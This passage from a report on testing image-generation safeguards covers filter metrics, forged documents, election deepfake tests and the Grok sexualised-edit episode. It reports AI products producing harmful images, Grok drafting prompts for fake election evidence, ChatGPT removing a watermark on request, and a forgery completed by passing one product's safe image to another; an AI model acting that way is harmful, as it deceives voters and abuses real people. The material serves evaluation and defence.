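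The review is good evidence that the risk deserves attention, but it doesn't measure its size. OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures the expert saw or how many were accurate enough to be useful. An expert can judge whether a diagram is correct, but finding out whether it helps novices would require comparing novices who have the diagram with novices who have only the text. Researchers could run this comparison with a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty.

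To test the biological filter, OpenAI assembled 772 images that fell into the risk category. It reports that the filter's recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) were comparable to those of its text filters, but it gives no figures for either. The set was large enough to support a published recall figure, since with 772 harmful images OpenAI could have measured a recall of 95 percent to within about 1.5 percentage points.

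Precision can't be measured on harmful images alone. If all 772 images were harmful, every flag would be correct, so even a filter that flagged everything would have 100 percent precision. OpenAI must have used some harmless images too, or measured precision in another way. Good harmless test images would include a school poster about cells and a hospital's guide to washing hands, because a filter is most likely to block those by mistake.

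OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with questions it uses to measure the biological and cybersecurity abilities of language models. It told the image model to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the final answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the threshold for high capability in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards anyway. The cybersecurity test was new, as OpenAI had considered the cybersecurity risk negligible in April because image models can't run code.

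A low score on such a test could mean that the model lacked the answers or that it couldn't write them legibly. To separate the two, a tester can supply some answers in the prompt and ask the model only to write them in a picture. If it gets only 70 percent of those right, drawing errors alone could make it fail many questions it could otherwise answer.

The expert review and the written answers also measure different things. A model could fail a hard biology question and still draw an accurate diagram from someone else's instructions. In ChatGPT, the main model, which knows far more biology than an image model needs to, can supply those instructions. A user could also upload a paper and ask for a diagram of its methods. Testing the image model alone therefore can't rule out a risk from the whole assistant. Testers should give the complete assistant the same biological material, compare a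 text answer with an illustrated one, and have experts judge how much the illustration adds.

### Blocking harmless requests

In both 2026 cards, OpenAI reports how often harmful pictures got past the filters but not how often the filters blocked harmless requests. The first rate is not enough to judge a filter, because one that blocked every request would let no harmful pictures through. In the earlier card for GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) measured both whether the system avoided unsafe pictures and whether it avoided refusing harmless requests.

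The missing figure matters because even a low rate of wrongful blocks could affect many people. Users make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026). If the filters wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, they would stop about 4 million images a week. The housing charity might be unable to make a graphic about domestic abuse or a poster for a suicide helpline.

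A tester can measure wrongful blocks with two sets of harmless requests. A random sample of ordinary requests shows how often the filter blocks a typical user. A set of near misses, such as the helpline poster, shows whether the filter distinguishes a sensitive subject from a harmful purpose. The tester should report the two results separately, because an average over both would depend mainly on how many near misses were included.

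The tester should also check whether the picture still shows what the user asked for. A model that makes requests safer can pass the filters by leaving out the sensitive part. Suppose the charity uploads its report and asks for a chart of why people lost their homes, and the assistant draws every cause except domestic abuse. A safety test would count the chart as safe, although it misrepresents the report. The tester would catch the omission by asking the fact questions used to compare a picture with its file.

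In November, OpenAI (2026) published a separate model card for the classifier it uses to detect child sexual abuse images. The card evaluates the classifier both offline and in live use, and discusses how to interpret precision in live use. A similar evaluation of the general image filters would help show how often they block ordinary users, which tests with adversarial prompts can't measure.

### Results by type of upload

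The 2026 cards also don't show how well the filters handle different uploads. In the September results, OpenAI put image-based requests into an "other" category with religious figures, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and invented pictures of real people. Sunburst failed on 1.64 percent of that category, but the rate for requests with an uploaded photograph could be much higher or lower.

This is the most important gap for a combined assistant. Photographs, PDF pages, pictures from earlier in the conversation and images from the web may reach the filters by different routes, so a low overall failure rate could hide a weakness in filtering one kind of upload. Yang and colleagues found such a weakness in older systems, which were poor at detecting unsafe images.

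To find such a weakness, the tester should request the same harmful results through each route and, for each route, count the harmful pictures drawn, the number caught, the number that reached the user, and the harmless requests blocked. If the requests differed between routes, the tester would need about 765 harmful requests per route to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent with no upload to 3 percent with a PDF. Using the same targets for both routes would usually reduce that number.

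Outside testers can estimate part of a filter's recall, even though they can't count the harmful pictures it stopped. They can upload pictures that people have already judged to break the rules, ask for a neutral edit such as a slightly brighter background, and count how many are blocked. This tests the checks on uploads, not the check on finished pictures. Testers should use only material they can legally hold, and staged scenes with fake blood are enough for testing violence.

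### Comparing companies

Companies usually test their filters with different prompts, rules and graders, so a failure rate of 1 percent at one company and 5 percent at another doesn't show which has the better filters. This applies to any figures that OpenAI, Google or xAI publish about their own systems.

Outside tests of the same products show how much the choice of prompts matters. In FVH-Bench, GPT Image 2 refused only 5.4 percent of requests for pictures with a harmful purpose, while OpenAI found that more than 99 percent of its adversarial prompts for Images 2.0 ended safely. These results are compatible but not interchangeable, because a system can answer a harmful request with a safe picture, and OpenAI counts only violations of its own rules.

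*A Safety Report* offers a fairer comparison because it tests two older image models on the same benchmark, T2ISafety. Google's Nano Banana Pro responded safely 52 percent of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did 40 percent of the time. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to change the prompt to draw something milder. Seedream relied more on blocking, and when a request got past its filters, the picture was often extremely harmful.

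Seedream's failures suggest that testers should record how harmful the missed pictures are as well as how many there are. Two systems that each let through ten pictures in 1,000 aren't equally safe if one lets through mild violations and the other lets through the worst pictures in the set. Seedream's failures are also a reason to look closely at Sunburst's sexual content results, where the filters do nearly all the blocking.

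### Retesting after each update

Results for these filters go out of date quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, published the system card for Images 2.5 on 8 September, and released Images 2.6 on 4 November. The September figures therefore covered the newest version for only eight weeks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card for 2.6.

The new version can also make animated GIFs, which a test of still pictures doesn't cover. A filter that checked only one frame could miss a harmful frame later in the animation. A filter that checked every frame separately could still miss a message that appears only when the frames run in order, as in the hateful picture stories described earlier. Testers should include both cases and keep the old still-picture prompts in the set to see whether anything that used to work has broken.

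A fixed set of test prompts isn't enough by itself, because developers can block those prompts without blocking similar ones. IBTimes UK (2026) reported in June that researchers at the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to make graphic, sexualised images by slightly changing a widely circulated instruction. OpenAI said it then added protections. After a fix like this, a tester should try the original instruction, new variations written by someone who hasn't seen the fix, and harmless requests that use similar words. If the original is blocked but the variations still produce harmful images, the filter is probably responding to the wording rather than the harm. If the harmless requests are now blocked too, the fix is too broad.

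## Testing for forged documents and false news images

A filter can recognise many violent pictures from the image alone, but a forged certificate may look just like a genuine one. Suppose the landlord with the unsafe boiler uploads a real safety certificate for another flat and asks the assistant for a copy with this flat's address, a recent date and this boiler's details. The result looks like an ordinary certificate, and it is a forgery only because no engineer inspected the boiler.

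A combined assistant can read the real certificate, work out what belongs in each field, write readings that suit the boiler, and draw a forged certificate with the same layout and logo. As with the edited photograph of the boiler, this requires both file reading and image generation. Someone could produce the same certificate with ordinary editing software, but only if they knew what to write and how to match the lettering.

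A tester has to measure how much the assistant adds to what a forger can do with ordinary software, and test whether the forged document or false image would pass the checks that people use in practice.

### Which check the forgery has to pass

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, reports that the evidence available to a checker depends on how the document is submitted. A phone photograph can show traces of editing, a high-resolution scan can preserve tiny printing, and only the physical document shows how the ink reacts to ultraviolet light. It helps to test these three checks separately.

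| Check | What the checker has | What can expose a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| A glance | A picture on a phone, for a few seconds | Garbled words, an impossible date |
| An upload check | A photograph or scan, examined by software and sometimes a person | Details that don't match, traces of editing |
| A forensic examination | The document itself, with magnification and special lighting | The wrong paper, ink or printing method |

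A forged document may fool a tenant but not a bank, or pass a bank's upload check but fail in a police laboratory. Few safety certificates ever reach a laboratory, so a test that uses only forensic examiners would understate the danger of a landlord's forged certificate.

A tenant can check a certificate by phoning the engineer named on it, and a bank can compare an identity document with official records. These checks don't depend on the picture, so better image generation doesn't help a forger get past them. Testers should record whether the organisation uses them.

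As in tests of filters, the test set has to include genuine documents. A checker who rejected 18 of 20 forgeries but also 60 of 200 genuine documents would be no use to a bank, because the bank would turn away 30 percent of its honest customers. Forgeries should also be rare in the test, since people who expect a forgery in every ten documents look more carefully than people who see one a year.

Testers should invent the organisation that issues the documents. They should submit the forgeries to a copy of a checking procedure, or get the checker's permission to use the real one. Sending a forged passport to a real bank would be a crime in many countries, even as part of a test.

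### Measuring the added help

An experiment can measure the added help directly. The tester gives 100 people with no design training a sample certificate from an invented inspection company and asks them to make one for a different boiler. Half have ordinary editing software and web search. The other half have these and a combined assistant, because a real forger could go back to the software if the assistant refused. These results are invented:

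| | Software only | Software and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per person | 70 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Passed a glance | 36 of 50 (72%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Passed an upload check | 25 of 50 (50%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Passed a forensic examination when printed | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

People who gave up count as failures. The assistant raises the success rate by 20 percentage points when the check is a quick glance, with a margin of error of about 15 points. It raises the rate by only 2 points at the upload check, but the margin of error there is about 20 points, so the experiment is too small to rule out a large effect.

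The assistant group made certificates that passed the upload check about five times as fast as the software group. It made 26 in about 12 hours (2.2 an hour), while the software group made 25 in about 58 hours (0.4 an hour). This difference would matter a great deal to someone filing hundreds of false claims, but very little to a landlord who needs only one certificate. Fact-checkers in the Reuters Institute's *Will AI-generated images create a new crisis for fact-checkers?* similarly worry less about news images themselves than about how fast people can make them.

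The tester can check whether the combination of file reading and image generation is responsible by adding one group with a text-only assistant and another with an image generator that doesn't accept uploads. If either group does as well as the one with the full assistant, the combination has added little.

The test should also include a similar but harmless request, such as the inspection company asking for a blank certificate in its own style. An assistant that refuses this request will frustrate many businesses. Since the assistant usually can't tell who is asking, testers should check whether it treats a blank template differently from a completed certificate with a named engineer's signature.

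### Identity documents

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) suggests that image models are poor at forging identity documents. Vinogradov asked a range of models to generate documents from scratch, place an existing template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait, and add text. The models copied the general layout and colours well but got fine details wrong. They smoothed out security patterns, distorted tiny letters, and gave portraits a digital look instead of the texture of engraving or ink. Several models put a bear on Californian driving licences, apparently because the bear is a symbol of the state.

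Some of these models date from 2022 and 2023, so their cartoonish faces don't show how current products perform. But Vinogradov found the faults in security patterns in newer models too, including Google's Nano Banana. Replacing a portrait also changed the texture elsewhere on the document, even when the instructions limited the edit to the portrait. This is consistent with the PaintBench results, where small edits spread over much of the picture.

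The study relies on expert judgement and gives no success rates. Vinogradov didn't submit the images to a working verification service, so the results are evidence of how they hold up under close inspection, not of whether they would pass upload checks. According to the study, blur, compression and poor lighting can hide the details an expert needs, and some services seem to check little beyond a document's general appearance.

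Das and colleagues are more worried in their July 2026 survey, arguing that generative AI lets people with very little technical skill make convincing forgeries. Their cases include a public demonstration in Bengaluru of realistic copies of Indian identity cards, and a North Korean hacking group that reportedly used AI to forge South Korean military identity cards. They also cite 2024 alerts from the FBI and the US Treasury's financial crime agency that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents for fraud. These alerts are good evidence that the practice exists, but they don't show how common it is. Das and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reports they cite give more evidence than others.

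The two works disagree most clearly about OnlyFake, an underground website that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents, which Das and colleagues describe as AI-generated. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in templates with ordinary image editing, and perhaps used AI for portraits and signatures. If so, OnlyFake shows that a market exists for documents that pass upload checks, but not that image models can make them. The site also raises the baseline for measuring how much an AI model helps forgers, because someone with no skill could already buy a fake licence for about $15.

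The works are easier to reconcile on the main question because they address different parts of it. Vinogradov asks whether a generated document would survive expert inspection, while Das and colleagues ask how much skill it takes to make one that gets accepted. A forgery can be easy to make and fail under magnification, yet still fool a bank that only checks the layout. The practical risk therefore depends heavily on how the bank checks documents. Automatic detectors don't eliminate this risk, since the strongest public models Das and colleagues tried missed more than a quarter of the generated cards.

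A tester could find out how much risk remains by sending the same generated and genuine documents through an upload check and to an expert. The test could also include stronger checks that Vinogradov mentions, such as asking customers for a short video in which they tilt the card to show its hologram. The documents should cover several alphabets, because Das and colleagues found that models often struggled to edit text in non-Latin scripts.

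### Receipts and insurance claims

Vinogradov's results offer little reassurance about receipts. A restaurant receipt is usually plain text on thin paper, with no hologram or engraved portrait for a forger to get wrong. The person who approves it may be a busy manager looking at a phone photograph. An assistant can also make the prices add up and calculate the tax correctly, avoiding some of the mistakes that used to give fakes away.

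Figures on AI-generated receipts often come from companies that sell software to detect them. These companies see many receipts, but they benefit from alarming figures, which usually depend on the accuracy of their own software. Suppose a company checks 100,000 receipts, of which 500 are AI-generated. If its software catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it flags 400 AI-generated receipts and 1,990 genuine ones, or 2,390 in total. If the company then reported that 2.4 percent of receipts were AI-generated, it would overstate the true rate of 0.5 percent nearly fivefold.

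A rise in the share of fake receipts that are AI-generated can be mistaken for a rise in fraud, even if the detection software is perfect. If an employer finds 100 fake receipts every year, and none were AI-generated last year but 40 are this year, forgers have changed their tools but fraud has not increased.

The wider fraud statistics have similar problems. Das and colleagues cite a survey by Forrester and Experian in which 69 percent of organisations considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents. Experian sells identity checks, and the survey measured opinions, not successful forgeries. Das and colleagues also cite losses of more than $35 billion a year from synthetic identity fraud, in which a criminal invents a person, often from a mixture of real and false details. "Synthetic" refers to the invented person, not to AI-generated documents, and criminals were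 committing this fraud long before image generators existed.

An employer could get better evidence by picking 2,000 receipts at random and comparing them with card payments or the shops' records. If 10 turned out to be fake, the true rate of fakes would probably be between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. Working out which of the 10 involved AI would be harder.

Insurance claims need a separate test because the picture often shows damage instead of a document. A driver could upload a photograph of an undamaged car and ask the assistant to add a dent to the door. The number plate and the street would still be genuine, so checking them wouldn't expose the edit. The test should compare an insurer who sees only that photograph with one who also asks for a second angle or inspects the car.

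### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how AI products respond to requests for fake evidence of election fraud. The tests ran from February to August 2026, before the US midterm elections in November.

In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, explains how they got chatbots to help with the prompts. All the major chatbots they asked gave advice on making the content convincing. When the researchers then asked them to write 100 prompts for fake evidence, most refused, but xAI's Grok complied. Its response included a warning that some of the prompts could lead to civil unrest, but also a note that election disinformation was not on its list of banned activities.

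Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool the researchers tried produced some convincing fakes. They included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo on official-looking letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden adds that the tools often add government seals and real officials without being asked. Editing software doesn't do this. Testers should therefore list every detail that makes a forgery more convincing and was not in the prompt.

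Two versions of ChatGPT also handled the memo differently. The slower, thinking version declined to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It offered one with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark instead, and refused to remove the mark. The fast version removed it on request. Testing each version separately with the original prompt could have missed this forgery, which combined the slow version's draft with the fast version's edit. A test should include switching versions partway through.

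In October, the researchers ran their image prompts again. The main changes they reported were:

| Product | Earlier tests | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast version | Removed the watermark from the fake memo | Drew the memo as a cartoon |
| ChatGPT, slow version | Offered a marked memo and kept the mark | Refused |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on postal voting | Made one, with some garbled text |
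| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark |

ChatGPT had also improved on the other election fraud prompts. It consistently answered them with cartoons, whereas earlier it had occasionally made realistic fakes. This is probably the most useful result of the retest, because it shows that a company can fix such a problem within months without refusing every request on the subject.

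*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports a retest of six image generators, but its title makes the results sound worse than they were. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), one company improved significantly, two made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others changed little. Gemini also kept its invisible watermark, but someone scrolling past the image wouldn't see it.

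Meta AI's change might be due to chance. If it had refused the executive order prompt half the time all along, a single attempt in each period would produce a refusal followed by a success one time in four. Repeating the prompt 20 times in each period would give much better evidence. Ahmed's account describes examples and patterns but doesn't give a failure rate for each product, so it can't be used to rank them.

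### Safe versions that another product can undo

Some products made most of the requested picture but left out the incriminating detail, rather than refusing. When the researchers asked the image and video tool Runway for a person tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added the missing ballots when asked.

In a test of Runway alone, the picture would probably count as safe. Gemini made only a small edit to a harmless-looking photograph. The forgery worked because Gemini could accept a picture made by another product, so people can misuse one assistant to finish a forgery they started in any other.

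A tester can measure this by collecting every safe substitute a product makes, uploading each one to several other assistants, and asking them to add the missing detail. Suppose a product receives 100 requests, refuses 50, makes 10 harmful pictures and makes 40 safe substitutes. If another assistant can restore the missing detail in 30 of those substitutes, the forger ends up with 40 harmful pictures instead of 10.

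Ahmed suggests that refusing outright may sometimes be better than offering a substitute image. The choice depends on how much work the substitute saves someone making a fake. Runway's picture already had the person, setting and lighting, and lacked only the ballots. A cartoon leaves much more to do, but testers should check this by asking another assistant to turn it into a photograph.

### Why NewsGuard's results look worse for ChatGPT

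Six days after Ahmed and Doyle's article, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources and tracks false claims, published a different test with much worse results for OpenAI. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases.

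The prompts and the scoring are more likely to explain the difference than a new model or a change in filters. Images 2.6 didn't come out until November, so both October results most likely come from Images 2.5. OpenAI could have changed its filters between the two tests without announcing it.

NewsGuard asked for disparaging pictures of candidates, whereas the Brennan Center asked for scenes and documents suggesting election fraud. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT to be cautious about ballots and drop boxes but still allow pictures of politicians, whom people often have good reason to caricature. ChatGPT's earlier image generator was fairly permissive about politicians. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest, and ChatGPT generated images of about half of them, including all the candidates for mayor of New York,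 according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

How a test scores cartoons could matter just as much. Ahmed treats ChatGPT's cartoons as an improvement because they no longer look like evidence. If the only criterion were whether a picture conveys a false claim, many of the same cartoons would be failures. Suppose 20 prompts lead to 4 refusals, 10 cartoons of the false claim and 6 realistic fakes. The failure rate is 80 percent if the cartoons count as failures and 30 percent if they don't.

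In August 2024, NewsGuard gave three image generators 20 prompts based on known false claims and applied a broad standard, counting images that could help spread those claims. Grok failed 16 times, Midjourney 9 times and OpenAI's DALL·E twice. If the 2026 test used the same standard, cartoons may account for part of the 80 percent. With only 20 prompts, a result of 80 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92 percent.

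The number of attempts also affects the failure rate, as it does with planted instructions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) ran 40 election prompts on four image generators and reported a failure rate of 41 percent. It counted a failure if the generator complied with either the plain prompt or a reworded one. Two independent attempts, each with a 23 percent chance of success, would produce about the same rate.

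OpenAI's own September failure rate for political prompts, 0.35 percent, differs even more sharply from NewsGuard's. It counts only violations of OpenAI's rules, and a picture that spreads a false claim about a candidate may not break them. If that explains the gap, better filters won't close it, because the filters already enforce OpenAI's rules.

In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders. The test probably used Images 2.6, so it doesn't show whether Images 2.5 would have done the same. It suggests that the caution ChatGPT showed in October with election fraud doesn't extend to every kind of political fake.

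Fake newspaper front pages are a good test because they combine a forged document with a false news image. The assistant has to write a headline in the newspaper's style, choose a picture and lay everything out under the right masthead. Turning the photograph into a cartoon wouldn't make the page much less convincing, because readers trust the newspaper's name and design. A filter has to detect that the newspaper never printed the page.

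Results vary by product and language. The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to make fake social media posts that appeared to come from real news outlets. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT made nearly all of the posts requested and the most convincing ones, while Gemini imitated the BBC and the New York Times. Copilot added a visible AI label, and Meta AI refused to include the false claim. But Meta AI also made the Brennan Center's fake executive order, so a chatbot that refuses to imitate a broadcaster may still imitate a government. German outlets were easier to fake than English-language ones, so there is reason to run the same prompts in every language a product supports.

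A test that could explain the October results would run both sets of prompts on the same products in the same week. It would divide the prompts by subject (named politicians or general fraud) and by form (photographs, official documents or news pages), and repeat each prompt several times. Graders would judge whether each picture conveys the false claim and, separately, whether a viewer could take it for real evidence.

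### Whether a false news image needs AI

As with certificates, the baseline for news images is what people can do without the assistant. In the 2024 US election, many of the viral fakes that PolitiFact examined were "cheap fakes", genuine material deceptively edited without AI. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people overestimated generative AI's effect on that year's elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Today's generators are much better at making realistic documents and front pages, so this argument may be weaker now. But it is still a good reason not to assume that a successful forgery changes votes. The Brennan Center and NewsGuard measured what the products would make, not how many people would see or believe it.

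A tester could measure how much a generated picture adds to belief in a false claim by showing the same claim to three groups. One group would see it with a genuine photograph and a false caption, another with a photograph that had a simple manual edit, and the third with a generated picture. The differences may be small. If 30 percent believed the claim with the false caption and 34 percent with the generated picture, the experiment would need about 2,130 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

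Testers should also measure how long fact-checkers take to expose each fake. If a fake was made by editing a photograph, fact-checkers may be able to find the original. In October 2026, a TikTok user posted a picture of Donald Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Seven weeks later, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) traced it to a June 2025 photograph that showed only Trump. A scene generated from scratch has no original, so fact-checkers have to rely on other evidence, such as where the event supposedly happened and whether anyone else recorded it. An assistant that edits uploads and generates new scenes can make both kinds of fake, so testers should time them separately.

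## Testing edits to photographs of real people

A tenant might let a housing charity print a photograph of her in her kitchen in its annual report. Anyone can then upload that page to an assistant that reads files and generates images, and ask it to change her clothes or expression. She didn't agree to that, she isn't in the conversation to object, and she may not find out until someone sends her the result. Fact-checkers may look into a fake picture of a president, but they are unlikely to check an edited photograph of a private person like her.

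If an edit starts from a private woman's own photograph, her neighbours will recognise her. Technical measures that protect famous people won't help her, because she isn't on any list of public figures.

### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit any image posted there with one click, using xAI's Grok. They could also request edits from Grok's account, which posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and many users asked for sexualised edits of photographs of other people, including children.

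In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) uses a random sample and a broader definition of sexualized images, which includes those of men, children and anyone in swimwear. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period.

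| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no estimated total |

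With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 65 percent is less than one percentage point. The classifier's errors matter more. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95 percent. If nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, the true share would be about 59 percent, and if nearly all were misses, it would be about 72 percent.

The Center also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women and girls in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size that came mostly from before the peak.

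Neither total measures how many images were made without consent. The Center didn't collect the requests or the original photographs, so its 3 million could include images people made from photographs of themselves. Some evidence suggests that consent was usually missing. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin read the requests in a sample of about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of people who called on Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post, although that figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests.

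### What X and the regulators did

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. Users of Grok's separate app and website could still generate sexual content in private.

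The problem continued after these changes. *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that WIRED magazine found users could still make sexualised deepfakes in June. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). These findings show that the safeguards still failed, but not how often.

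Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and the related duties on reporting and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open then, with no provisional finding against X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

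The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, which was still pending on 3 December (Vergnolle, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports didn't assess Grok, although X had built it into the platform.

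Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers need adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

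The ban is worded more narrowly than the definitions behind the Grok estimates. A picture of someone in an ordinary bikini counts towards the Center's 3 million, but it doesn't obviously show intimate parts or explicit activity. The Commission's guidelines may settle such cases, but they are still a draft, open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until then, testers should report revealing clothing, nudity and sexual activity separately, so readers can apply whichever definition they need.

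### Separating the filter, the policy and the audience

A harmful edit can get through because a filter fails to block something the company's rules prohibit, or because the rules allow it. The product may then make the harm worse by publishing the edited image to a large audience. All three problems seem to have contributed to the Grok case.

X's announcement that it would "no longer" allow images of real people in revealing clothing implies that it had previously allowed them. According to Hutchinson, Musk had at first defended users' right to generate whatever was legal. X's policy was the main cause of those images. The sexualised images of children are better evidence of weak filters, because X also declared zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation.

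Publishing the pictures harmed the people in them more than a private file would have, and it showed other users what they could ask for. Limiting the account to paying users reduced the number of images, without any announced change to what it would draw. The one-click feature and Musk's own post came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

A tester can classify each harmful result by checking whether the company's published rules allow it and recording who could see it. Suppose a test produces 100 harmful edits, of which the rules allow 70 and prohibit 30. A filter that enforced those rules perfectly would still let 70 through. If the company stopped posting results automatically, none of the 100 would be public by default, but users could still save and share them.

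### Why a benchmark can't predict the number of images

The number of harmful images that people make depends on three quantities:

harmful images = requests × share of requests that are harmful × share of harmful requests that get through.

An adversarial benchmark estimates only the last one, the miss rate. In this invented example, two products have the same miss rate:

| | Photo edits requested a week | Harmful share | Miss rate | Harmful images a week |
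|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Product B | 5 million | 20% | 1% | 10,000 |

Product B gets a twentieth as many requests as Product A but makes 100 times as many harmful images. It would need a miss rate of 0.01 percent to make as few as Product A. Real products can differ a lot in their mix of requests. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that put sexual uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that traffic may be harmless, since sexual content doesn't have to show a real person, but Grok's mix is probably very different from an office assistant's.

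The miss rate in use can also differ from the benchmark's. Most people try less hard than a professional tester to get past a filter, but they can copy a request that worked for someone else. The Guardian reported that X users were coaching one another. Public results can therefore increase all three quantities at once.

Counting published images doesn't give the miss rate either. Three million sexualised images could come from 3.3 million requests at a miss rate of about 90 percent, or from 30 million at 10 percent. Even at 0.52 percent, OpenAI's published failure rate for adversarial sexual prompts, 3 million harmful requests would produce about 15,600 harmful images.

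To estimate harm from real usage, a company can draw a random sample of edits and have trained reviewers judge each one alongside the upload and the request. If only one edit in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 20,000 will contain about two harmful edits, so reviewers should check a larger share of the edits that a classifier flags and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They still need a random sample of the unflagged edits to find what the classifier misses. The company should also count how many people are depicted and how many views the images get, because making 1,000 images of one person does a different kind of harm from making one image each of 1,000 people.

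Outside researchers depend on access to the data. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The Grok estimates cover only pictures posted on X, not any that users made privately in the app.

### Testing without harming anyone

Tests should never use photographs of people who haven't agreed to take part, and nobody should try to generate sexual images of children, even to show that a filter fails. Making or keeping such images can be a crime whatever the purpose. Testers also need legal advice for each country involved and a plan for unexpected illegal output, including when to stop and whom to notify.

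Many tests can be run without generating a sexual picture. A developer can switch off the image tool and check whether the system would have refused the request. This produces no harmful picture, but it doesn't test the filter on finished pictures. Outside testers can't switch off the tool in a finished product, so they should limit themselves to harmless edits unless they have an agreement with the company.

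If a test needs a real person, adult volunteers should consent in writing to each type of edit. A general model release isn't enough, because under the EU ban consent has to be specific to the generation or manipulation. Volunteers should be able to withdraw, and the testers should delete the pictures on an agreed date. Synthetic faces avoid the need for consent if they don't closely resemble anyone real. But a system may treat them differently from real photographs, for instance because the file contains data marking it as AI-generated. Testers can check this by requesting the same harmless edits for synthetic and real faces and comparing the refusal rates.

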